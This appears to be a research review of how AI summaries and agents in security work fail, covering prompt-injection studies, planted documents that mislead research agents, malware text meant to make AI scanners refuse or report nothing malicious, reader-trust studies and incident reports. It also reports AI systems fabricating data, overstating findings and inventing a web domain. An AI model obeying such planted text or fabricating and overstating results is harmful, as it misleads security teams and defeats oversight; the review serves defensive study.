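The exact rates probably won't hold for newer models. The researchers built a simulated analyst based on earlier published results, and it predicted that the best-known kind of injection would succeed against an undefended classifier 92% of the time. Against GPT-4o mini, that kind of injection never succeeded in classification, although it did in up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. A security team that tested only that kind would have thought the system much safer than it was.

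### Injected text in specifications and compliance documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) examined documents that companies exchange with suppliers and regulators. The models were given six tasks, including summarising chemical hazards, extracting the terms of supplier bids and writing quality-inspection reports. The attacker could place an instruction in the source document or add it to the end of the prompt. Adding it to the prompt requires some access to the company's own system, whereas placing it in the document requires only that the company's model reads the attacker's document.

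Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the injections succeeded, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of models. Injections succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials on each of three small open-weight models (from Qwen, Meta and Mistral), compared with an average of 33% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The table breaks down the results for those two. The 63% was calculated from GPT-4o's average and its other four rates.

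| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | 100% | 45% |
| Leave out required information | 63% | 5% |
| Break the required format | 46% | 1% |
| Reveal confidential information | 40% | 2% |
| Override the original instructions | 30% | 0% |
| All aims | 56% | 11% |

False facts had the highest success rate in all six jobs, from 74% to 97%. Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept them because correcting information is a normal user request. This is a problem for summaries because a false fact looks like any other sentence and is harder to notice than a broken format.

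Instructions in the source document succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 73% for instructions added to the prompt. The lower figure is more relevant to threat research, where the attacker usually controls a document but not the analyst's prompt.

Software scored the trials by searching the output for signs of the injection, such as a phrase the attacker wanted included. This method could overstate some attack success rates. In one trial, Claude reported that the document contained an instruction to change a price, quoted the false price and used the correct one. A simple search for the false price would count that as a successful attack. But a warning can also do harm. In another trial, Claude warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place and included the number in the warning.

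The paper also calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so it is unclear which model did so well. It reports 3,000 trials, but the design it describes should have produced 4,500, and it doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers didn't test a dedicated defence. They think forbidding extra fields in the output made it harder to break the format, but they didn't run a comparison without that rule. They recommend checking facts against several sources and having people review the output.

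### How far injection can be prevented

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, thinks prompt injection may never go away completely. The NCSC warns against comparing it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field such as a website's search box. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Current language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text they are given.

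The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it can be persuaded to use the access it has been given on someone else's behalf. The defences against injected logs were only partly successful, which is consistent with this view and is a reason to limit what a summarising model may do. Even a perfect defence against injection would not remove false content from the sources.

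### How one misleading document changed research reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often research agents accept a false conclusion. Their experiment, which the SmoothScore paper cites, used 100 questions on subjects such as finance and chemistry. The researchers gave each question one specific false conclusion and checked authoritative sources to confirm it was false. A model then wrote documents supporting that conclusion in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. None of the documents contained instructions to the agent.

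The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three Chinese models. No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did when one document was added, averaged over the six combinations of system and model. Mentioning the false conclusion did not count as adopting it.

The 0% is not very impressive, because many of the conclusions were detailed inventions that an agent would be unlikely to reach by chance, such as one about a feature that a chemistry program doesn't have. But because they were so unlikely, it is clear that the planted document caused the change. Adding more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

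Several other factors affected the result:

- **Style:** Documents that looked like papers misled the agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts with the same conclusion.
- **Apparent source:** The rate was 61.0% for prestigious institutions and 46.2% for obscure ones.
- **Timing:** When the documents appeared in the first search, the rate was 40.5%. When they appeared just before the agent wrote its report, it was 85.5%. Agents that met the false claim early may have found better evidence later.

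A document's position in the search results hardly mattered.

The models could recognise the documents as false when asked directly. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of those models later accepted the false conclusions while doing research. A real attacker's document wouldn't have been selected this way, so it could be harder to recognise.

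Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't change its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. An agent might reasonably give its user's files more weight than an unknown web page, so these rates may not apply to documents planted online.

The researchers tested two defences on DeerFlow, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling the agent to verify important claims lowered the range to 37% to 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20% to 58%. Combining the defences worked best for two of the models, with rates as low as 15%, but the third model's rate was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could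 find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in how agents plan their research. They planted five documents, tested 25 questions and scored how much of each report was contaminated, weighting some kinds of claim more than others. The average score was 26.4%. As the agents built on earlier findings, planted material moved from the report's framing into its factual premises, where a reader may be less likely to question it. In a test on only 10 questions, a defence that tied each follow-up question to the original one lowered the score from 38.5% to 18.3%.

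### Detecting fabricated threat reports

Another approach is to screen threat reports before a model summarises them. Janku, Xiao and Caris describe a system called VeraCTI in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a paper for a June 2025 conference. VeraCTI uses a language model to extract a report's main claims and indicators. It then searches for articles that support or contradict the claims, looks up the indicators in public databases and estimates how likely the report is to be misleading.

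The researchers tested VeraCTI on 50 genuine reports, 50 that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had invented, and 50 genuine reports that they had partly altered, for example by replacing indicators with harmless ones or exaggerating the severity.

| Type of report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fully fabricated | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Partly altered | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
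| Overall | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

VeraCTI missed two of the fabricated reports but misjudged eleven of the altered ones. The altered reports are probably the bigger threat, because an attacker who copies a real report and changes one address keeps all of its supporting evidence. Janku and colleagues found that subtle changes to technical details or conclusions were especially hard to detect.

The system also wrongly flagged six genuine reports, often ones that described new threats few other sources had covered or that contained few indicators. This is a serious drawback, because the first report of a new attack has little to corroborate it and may be the one a security team most needs to read.

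False alarms would also be a problem in daily use, where genuine reports presumably far outnumber fakes. If a team received 990 genuine reports and 10 fabricated ones, VeraCTI would, at these error rates, flag about 119 of the genuine reports and nearly all the fakes, so more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong.

A second system, *LRCTI* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), condenses a report into a short claim and then searches a collection of security texts for evidence, up to several times if the first results are weak. On a set of 1,000 items labelled credible or not, it reached an average F1 of 0.91 across the two labels. GPT-3.5, the model inside the system, scored 0.78 on its own. The labels reflect the reliability of the source as well as the content, so the test doesn't measure only how well the system detects fabrication. The system also doesn't check false details that it drops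 when condensing the report.

The scores don't quite fit the description of the data. Given the published recall for each label, an accuracy of 93.6% would require about 78% of the test items to have the same label, but the full dataset is split 55% to 45%. Tang and colleagues also had eight students judge 40 claims using evidence found by either the new system or an older one. The students did somewhat better with the new system's evidence (F1 of 0.82 against 0.76), but we can't conclude much about professional analysts from such a small sample.

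### Attempts in real malware

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempts are malware files containing text aimed at AI analysis tools. Fetterman (2026) treats this as a class of techniques called AI-analysis evasion in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, from Cisco's threat-research group Talos.

In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described the first publicly documented case of malware containing text meant to make a model report that it had found nothing malicious. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the text and continued the analysis. The malware looked like an unfinished prototype.

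Some later samples contain text meant to make the model refuse to analyse the file. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) tested one from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The text stopped the analysis in every Claude set-up Cohen tried and in Gemini's programming interface. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified the malware.

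In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the malware correctly before a separate safety filter deleted its answer. The malware then gets through if the software around the model records the refusal as "nothing found". Cohen notes that the results apply to particular products at a particular time and will change as companies adjust their filters.

In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, Markovic (2026) reported a similar attempt in August. ESET named the technique in *GuardBreaker* (2026) and warned that a scanner's refusal could help the attacker. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), no public report has named a model or product that the planted text defeated.

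Researchers quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) say that conventional tools, such as pattern-matching rules and checks on a program's behaviour, still detect malware containing this kind of text, and that it mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model first. The text can even make malware easier to detect. Koi, another security company, trained its scanner to look for code that tries to manipulate AI tools, and the scanner flagged a malicious npm package because of such text.

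For other samples, only the attacker's aim is known. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that SentinelLABS researchers link to North Korea with high confidence. The malware contains text designed to make an AI agent abandon or cut short its analysis, but the researchers report no test of whether the text works. None of the conventional antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning site, detected the malware at the time, but this is not evidence that the text worked, because the text targets language models.

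OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), a summary of this case labelled as AI-generated, nevertheless presents the malware's aim as something it achieved. It states that the malware manipulates AI tools, "causing them to misinterpret or abort analysis", and that this enables data theft. A security team that read only this summary would conclude that the technique had already worked.

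## Studies of how readers trust and check summaries

The reader is often the last person who can catch a faulty summary. Whether they catch it depends on how much they trust it and whether they open the source. Researchers have measured readers' trust much more often than whether they check the source.

### Over-reliance and two kinds of confidence

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output with less checking than its error rate warrants. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man counts it as a vulnerability in its own right and advises people to open the original document instead of trusting a summary alone. How much checking is enough depends on the use, so an analyst deciding whether to read a report can check its summary less than one about to block an address.

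To show whether people over-rely on a model's outputs, a study has to establish which outputs were wrong, and most of the studies below didn't. The share of outputs people accept isn't enough to show this. Suppose an analyst receives 100 summaries, five of them faulty, and accepts 95. She may have rejected exactly the five faulty ones, or she may have rejected five sound ones and accepted every faulty one.

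The model's confidence, whether calculated from probabilities or expressed in words, differs from the reader's confidence in the model. The reader's confidence can change while the model and its text stay the same. For example, if a summary says that a group was "possibly" behind an attack, a link to a well-known security company might persuade the reader that the group was definitely responsible.

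### Judging research abstracts by how they read

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether people trained in machine learning could tell if a person or a language model had written an abstract. Most of the 69 participants had a doctorate or were working on one. The researchers prepared three versions of the abstract for each of 150 papers from before ChatGPT's release: the original, the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open-weight model), and one that the same model wrote from the full paper.

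About half the participants had to guess the author of abstracts. They were right 35 times out of 98 (36%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. They called only ten abstracts fully model-written, and seven of those guesses were wrong. One participant credited a model-written abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem".

The other participants learned how each abstract had been written. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

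| Version | Trust, author hidden | Trust, author disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Model-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Model-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

When participants saw all three versions side by side, they chose the model-edited one 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. This difference came from the participants who knew who had written each version, who chose the edited one 55% of the time. Those who didn't know showed no significant preference. The paper presents the overall result as a preference for edited abstracts, but participants may have liked the idea of a person working with a model more than they liked the text.

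Akpinar and colleagues also suggest that disclosure itself raises trust, even in fully model-written abstracts, but the average for those abstracts rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. Only the second figure was significantly above zero, but that doesn't make the small rise between them meaningful.

The participants never saw the papers, so they couldn't check whether an abstract was faithful. The experiment is good evidence that even expert readers can't identify a model's work by its style, but it didn't test whether they would notice an error.

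### What citations do to trust

In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) varied how answers were presented while keeping their wording the same. They showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI search gave in January 2024 to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the plain text, labelled as AI-generated. Other groups saw it with links to sources, coloured highlighting, ratings from other users or an explanation of how AI search works, and one group saw it as an ordinary search result.

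Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the average of those ratings was the trust score. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Change in presentation | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One link broken or irrelevant, compared with all links valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
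| Highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only doubtful claims highlighted, compared with doubtful and supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Mostly negative user ratings, compared with mostly positive | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Explanation added | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Shown as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links raised trust about equally whether or not one of them was bad. This is worrying for summaries with citations, because the mere presence of links seems to have raised trust. The effect was small, though, at less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers also replaced only one link in each answer, so a participant who tried a different link would have found a real source.

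Li and Aral recorded all clicks on a page, including those on the rating questions, but not which sources people opened. When answers included links, participants made 0.33 more clicks per page and stayed about six seconds longer. If every extra click went to a source, participants opened about one source for every three answers. Participants put the most effort into their first question, yet those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less.

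People who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, which Li and Aral suggest may reflect less critical reading. The link is very weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page, and trust explained roughly 0.1% of the variation in time.

The participants received a fixed $2.40, so they lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. A security analyst who has to defend a decision has more reason to click, but one with a long queue has less time, so analysts could click more or less often than the participants did.

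Two of Google's answers contained errors of their own. One, about how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article on deflation. Li and Aral left both answers out of the comparison of good and bad links, so it tests whether people noticed a bad citation, not a false statement in the text.

### What displayed uncertainty does

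The researchers added the coloured highlighting themselves, using evidence from the web, although the paper's abstract describes it as showing the model's confidence in its own conclusions. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims that other online sources contradicted. The result therefore concerns warnings based on outside evidence and may not apply to a display of the model's own probabilities.

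The abstract also states that highlighting reduces trust whether confidence is high or low. The experiment had no version with only green highlighting, so it can't show what a signal of high confidence does by itself. The figures suggest that most of the drop in trust came from the orange highlighting. If the two versions were about equally common, the version with only orange would account for nearly all of the average drop, and the version with both colours would have had almost no effect.

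The warnings lowered trust in disputed claims, as they should, but didn't make people read more closely. Participants who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each page than those who saw plain text. The researchers had removed links from this version, so the experiment couldn't show whether readers would go to the source if a highlighted claim had a link beside it.

### How readers interpret unqualified statements

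Even readers who don't trust a summary too much can misjudge it by taking a sentence more broadly than its writer meant. *Generics in science communication*, by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, studied statements about whole categories, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which doesn't specify how many patients benefit or which ones. The researchers asked laypeople, scientists and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, how widely such statements apply and how credible they are.

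Laypeople judged the statements more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the difference would matter in practice.

This makes overgeneralisation in model-written summaries more serious, because readers can interpret broad wording even more broadly. If a summary states that "the group exploits VPN appliances", the researcher who investigated the group may take this to mean the three intrusions in the report, while a manager may take it to mean any company with such a device. A second model that summarises the summary might also present the claim as a general fact. Security analysts are neither laypeople nor the scientists in this study, and it is unknown where they would fall between the two.

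### What security staff say about summaries

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence. One security chief called the task "pretty straightforward", because models were built to produce language. But most participants rejected models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

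Under that division, summarising is treated as the safe part of the work, which Google's test on incident records doesn't support. An error in a summary can also affect the decisions that these practitioners want people to make, since the person deciding may have read only the summary.

The participants did worry about over-reliance. SOC staff usually complain about false alarms, but these practitioners expected that delegating more work to models would lead to missed attacks. The interviewers showed everyone a list of five risks that included over-reliance, which may have made it more prominent, although participants also raised concerns before they saw the list. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check a model's output.

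Online discussions have a similar weakness. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models, written between December 2022 and September 2025 in three cybersecurity forums on Reddit. Such posts can reveal uses and complaints that an interviewer wouldn't think to ask about, but they come from people who chose to post, and readers can't confirm what they did at work.

### What analysts asked a model

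Usage logs don't depend on what people remember. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The largest group, 31%, were about computer commands, often in the form "what does this do?" In another 22%, analysts asked the model to write or improve text, such as an incident description.

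In about seven in ten exchanges, analysts asked one question and didn't follow up. These single questions made up about 41% of all questions. The rest formed 532 conversations, more than half of which had only two questions. Few analysts, then, were using the model to challenge its own answers. They may have checked the answers elsewhere, which the logs wouldn't show.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. The analysts' questions fit that description, but an explanation can also influence a decision. If the model wrongly describes a command as a routine update, the analyst may close the alert without asking for a verdict. The researchers studied the analysts' behaviour, so they didn't assess whether the model's answers were correct or what the analysts did with them.

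### What analysts kept, changed and deleted

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at what happens to a model's text, in a study of an assistant that two of the researchers built while working as analysts in a university SOC. The assistant reads an alert, looks up evidence in logs and reputation services, and drafts a report for the ticket, the SOC's record of the case. It mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, which is small enough to run on the SOC's own hardware.

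The researchers compared the drafts with the final reports for 108 tickets, handled by six experienced analysts between late April and July 2026. The analysts reused some or all of the text on 98 tickets (91%), and on 35 of those they used it word for word. They agreed with the draft's verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%). Analysts therefore sometimes reused a draft's text but rejected its verdict.

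The drafts called 40 alerts uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of these as harmless and deleted the model's stated uncertainty from the tickets. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same type of connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts had local information that the model lacked, so their greater confidence may often have been justified. However, someone who reads the closed ticket later won't learn that there was any doubt.

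The analysts also caught mistakes. One alert included the hash of a known password-stealing program as background. The assistant reported the program as if it had been found on the computer in question, and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. In another draft, the assistant invented a suspicious web domain that fitted the pattern described in the alert. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

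Banstola and colleagues take the second case as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it shows this for only one analyst on one occasion. Nobody independently reworked the tickets, so the number of errors that got through is unknown. Judging by the published counts, analysts also agreed with all 38 drafts that called an alert harmless. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 may have been correct, but wrongly calling an alert harmless is the error that lets an attacker in.

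### Whether evidence beside the text leads to checking

The analysts barely used the assistant until the researchers made its evidence easier to inspect. At first, the assistant reported its lookup results as text, and analysts were unwilling to rely on them. One repeated every lookup by hand. In late May, the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the assistant rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 later reports.

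The instructions given to the model and other things also changed over those months, so the screenshots may not explain the whole rise. But they let the analyst confirm a result at a glance, and the model couldn't have faked an image of a reputation service's page because it could produce only text.

However, a screenshot confirms only the lookup, not the conclusion drawn from it. In the case of the password-stealing program, the assistant did look up the hash, and a screenshot of the result would have been genuine, but the assistant wrongly connected the hash with that computer. A screenshot also can't show what the assistant failed to look up.

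The paper reports another sign of trust when analysts wrote their own instructions for the model. Drafts written under those instructions had a median similarity to the final report of 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The higher similarity may partly reflect trust, but a draft that already has the layout an analyst likes also needs less editing.

### Speed without accuracy

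Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The table compares their median time when using the assistant to their own earlier estimates of how long the work took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median with the assistant | Estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

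Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and they may have picked the ones it handled well. For A5, the assistant could have saved or lost time, depending on how many of the tickets were complex. No accuracy figures accompany any of these times.

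Other reports of time savings have the same gap. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, lists a small study in which an assistant cut analysts' investigation time by 37%, and case studies in which another assistant cut the time spent on reports by 58%. The survey gives time as the measure for both, but analysts who stop opening sources also finish sooner, so the savings could come from better tools or from less checking.

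Some results suggest that model assistance can improve people's work. Google's incident study also tested summaries that analysts and the model wrote together. According to Banstola and colleagues, this approach could reduce effort and make the summaries more readable and consistent. The best sign of improved accuracy comes from the small LRCTI experiment with students, but it compared two assistants, so it doesn't show how either would compare with no assistance.

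### What each method can measure

In a laboratory task, researchers can decide in advance which outputs are wrong, then count both the faulty outputs that people accept and the sound ones that they reject. These tasks are less realistic than daily work, since participants rarely face a full alert queue or the consequences of a mistake. Interviews and surveys can explain why people skip checks and which failures they fear, but they are a poor measure of how often people check. Logs record real work, and comparing drafts with final reports shows exactly what an analyst changed. These records can omit a source that the analyst opened in another window, and researchers can't use them to count errors that neither they nor the analyst noticed.

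No published study appears to have measured how often security analysts notice that a summary has dropped a caveat. To test this, researchers could write accurate summaries of real threat reports and remove one important caveat from half of them. Working analysts would receive the summaries with links to the originals and decide what to patch or block. The researchers would record who opened the source, who noticed the omission and whether the decision changed. They would also need to count how often analysts reported omissions in the complete summaries, because an analyst who distrusts every summary would catch every omission but save no time.

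The recorded cases of readers catching errors are so far a poor guide to the result. The analyst who exposed the invented domain could see it in the summary and ask about it, but a reader who sees only the summary has no such prompt when a caveat is missing.

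## Reported incidents in security work

Published accounts of errors in real security work cover only the errors that somebody caught. Four reports from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to how a model-written summary of threat research could go wrong, though none clearly shows a security team acting on a faulty one.

### Three false or outdated news stories

CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, an April 2026 article by Mary Catherine Sullivan and Brett Callow, describes three incidents. In the first, a language model made up a data breach at a company, with technical details. A reporter at a reputable outlet picked up the story and asked for comment. Within hours, the company was drafting statements about the breach.

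The second story was about a real breach that another company had dealt with years earlier. When a news site that had covered the breach redesigned its pages, its old articles got new addresses and timestamps. Search engines indexed them as new, AI-powered news aggregators flagged a developing story, and the company had to answer questions about the breach again. This could happen without a model inventing anything, even if the old article was accurate apart from its date.

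In the third incident, a cybersecurity publication reported that a business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a trusted contact, had cost a British company nearly £1 billion. The article quoted a well-known security researcher who had never spoken to the publication. A model had made up the quotations. Sullivan and Callow don't say whether the fraud took place.

Both authors work at FTI Consulting, which advises companies on how to communicate in such crises. They are well placed to hear about these incidents, but they also have a commercial interest in presenting them as a growing threat. They withheld the names because, according to an editor's note, full disclosure could cause harm. The editors also wrote that CyberScoop "confirmed with the authors" that the incidents took place. That wording suggests that the editors asked the authors, not that they contacted the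 companies or saw documents.

The only known harm was lost staff time, and the article gives no hours or sums of money. Sullivan and Callow warn that a false story could also attract regulators or lead business partners to cut connections, but they don't report that either happened in these cases. The line under the headline overstates what the article reports: "Three incidents. No actual breaches. Full-scale crisis response." The second story began with an actual breach, and the article describes no crisis response to the third. A model's summary based on that line would repeat both errors.

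### A malware article that analysts couldn't check

*LLMs in Security Research* (September 2026), from the German antivirus vendor G DATA, describes a smaller but better-explained problem. Someone sent the company a file that its products had not detected, along with a link to an article that supposedly analysed it. G DATA's analysts found that the file was clean, so the article was either wrong about it or described a different file. The article didn't include a file hash, which would have shown which file it was about.

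The article did list the IDs of some browser extensions, but an extension can keep its ID when its developer changes the code. The article was a few months old, and by then the IDs led to different files from the ones its author had analysed.

The wording also made G DATA's analysts suspect that a model had written the article. They didn't treat the wording as proof, and the post's author mentions being told that text written without any AI "sounds kinda like AI". In an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, trained readers guessed authorship little better than chance, which supports that caution. G DATA argues that authorship doesn't matter because nobody could verify the article's findings.

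The case therefore provides no evidence about how often models make mistakes. It does show that a faithful summary may not be enough, since a summary could match this article perfectly and still not tell the security team whether the file was dangerous. A summary could also cause this problem by omitting hashes that the original report included.

G DATA verified only that the file it received was clean. It left out the names of those involved to avoid blaming anyone, and it doesn't give a hash for the clean file, so outsiders can't check its account. The harm was lost analyst time, which G DATA doesn't quantify.

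### An experiment with a team of AI analysts

For a weekend project, Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, built a team of AI agents to carry out structured analytical techniques. Intelligence analysts use these methods to counter their own biases, for example by listing several explanations for an event and trying to refute each one. The work is slow and needs trained people, so companies rarely have time for it. The system divided it into six roles:

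1. An interviewer asked the customer what they needed to know and why, and turned the answer into smaller questions.
2. A planner chose sources from a database in which each had a trust score.
3. A collector copied relevant passages word for word, without interpreting them. It never saw the main question, so that it wouldn't look for evidence to support a particular answer.
4. A coordinator chose which techniques to apply.
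5. A group of analyst agents proposed scenarios, tried to refute them, weighed the evidence and checked assumptions.
6. A reporter wrote up the result for the customer.

Dimyanoglu concluded that the system didn't work. The post's title is a question followed by the answer "Apparently Not", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one prototype.

The design leaves room for unsupported claims because the rule about copying passages word for word applied only to the collector. The analyst agents began by using a creative technique to generate a broad list of scenarios. A model asked to think of possible attackers could easily name a famous hacking group from its training data, even if the collected material never mentioned that group. The trust scores would not help much, because they are assigned to sources and a name recalled from training data has no source to score.

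Requiring quotations in the finished report would not solve the problem either. The report could accurately quote a passage the collector found about an intrusion at a telephone company, then attribute the intrusion to a group that no source mentions. The quotation would pass a check, but it wouldn't support the attribution. Searching the collected material for each group's name would show that the group is missing, although some sources use other names for the same group.

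The reporter's instructions could make such a gap harder to see, because they called for a clear position and a main judgement that the customer could read in under 30 seconds without going through caveats and methodology.

An unsupported name may be correct, and an analyst might welcome a suggestion from a model's memory if the report labelled it as one. Dimyanoglu's is the only account of the experiment. There is no sign that a customer relied on the output, so the only loss was apparently the time spent building the system.

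### An attacker misled by a model

The fourth report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. It states that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", which hindered the group.

Anthropic gives two kinds of example. Claude claimed to have obtained login credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. In the second case, the information could have been correct, with only its importance overstated. The attackers had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, which slowed them down, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much.

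Part of Claude's task resembled summarising, because it wrote up its findings for people who had little time to read them. In a typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. But Claude was describing its own actions rather than a published report, and the operators had deceived it about the purpose of the work.

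Anthropic publishes no counts, so "frequently" and "occasionally" could cover a wide range of rates. It also doesn't name the version of Claude, which is at least a year old. Anthropic suggests that other companies' leading models probably behave similarly, but acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Its account of Claude's fault is more credible because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, but the report contains no transcripts or indicators that would let outsiders test it.

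The statement also appears only in the executive summary. The detailed sections describe how Claude tested stolen credentials and documented its work, but they don't mention these errors. When a summary lacks a caveat, the full text usually contains it. Here, a model that summarised only the detailed sections would not have the caveat in its input.

### Unfounded vulnerability reports

Software maintainers have received far more invented findings, because people can generate a vulnerability report with a model and submit it without checking it. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer showed one report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. According to LWN, a Linux news site, curl tried requiring people to disclose their use of AI, banning some submitters and publicly shaming others.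 None of this worked well enough, and the project ended its bug bounty, which paid for reports, early in 2026.

The problem has since changed, at least for curl. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the improvement to March and lists more than two dozen other projects whose developers saw the same trend. By October, invented reports were "practically gone", according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Every recent report to curl had involved AI, and most were accurate but too long. Their main weakness was judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and how severe it was.

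Maintainers' policies now have to deal with the number of reports as well as false ones. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). The Linux kernel project has also rewritten its rules for reporting security bugs (Pogorelec, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, 2026). Bugs found with AI now go through the kernel's public process with no period of secrecy, because different people find the same ones so quickly (Rudra, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, 2026).

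On 1 October, Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). A Linux Foundation survey also found that low-quality AI submissions still hit the largest projects hardest, so curl's experience is not universal (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026).

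### How one claim can look like several

A false claim becomes harder to recognise once other publications repeat it. Suppose a blog reports a breach that never happened. A newsletter summarises the blog post, and a vendor's daily digest summarises the newsletter. An analyst then asks a model whether the company has had a breach. The model finds all three pages and answers that multiple sources confirm the breach. Each page contains the claim, so a tool that checks the answer against its citations would approve the answer.

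The repetition can make the analyst feel much more confident. Suppose she first thinks the breach is as likely to be real as not, and that a page of this kind is four times as likely to report a breach that happened as one that didn't. One page raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three pages based on separate reporting would raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if the second and third pages copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence and she should still be only 80% confident.

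The same statement can appear in several sources even when each quotes it accurately. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, reprints an Ars Technica article that quotes Anthropic's statement about Claude's errors. A search could therefore return the statement from Anthropic, Ars Technica and the database, although all three come from one paragraph by Anthropic. The article attributes the quotation and includes an outside researcher's doubts about how new the attack was, but a summary that dropped the attribution could make one company's account look like an established finding.

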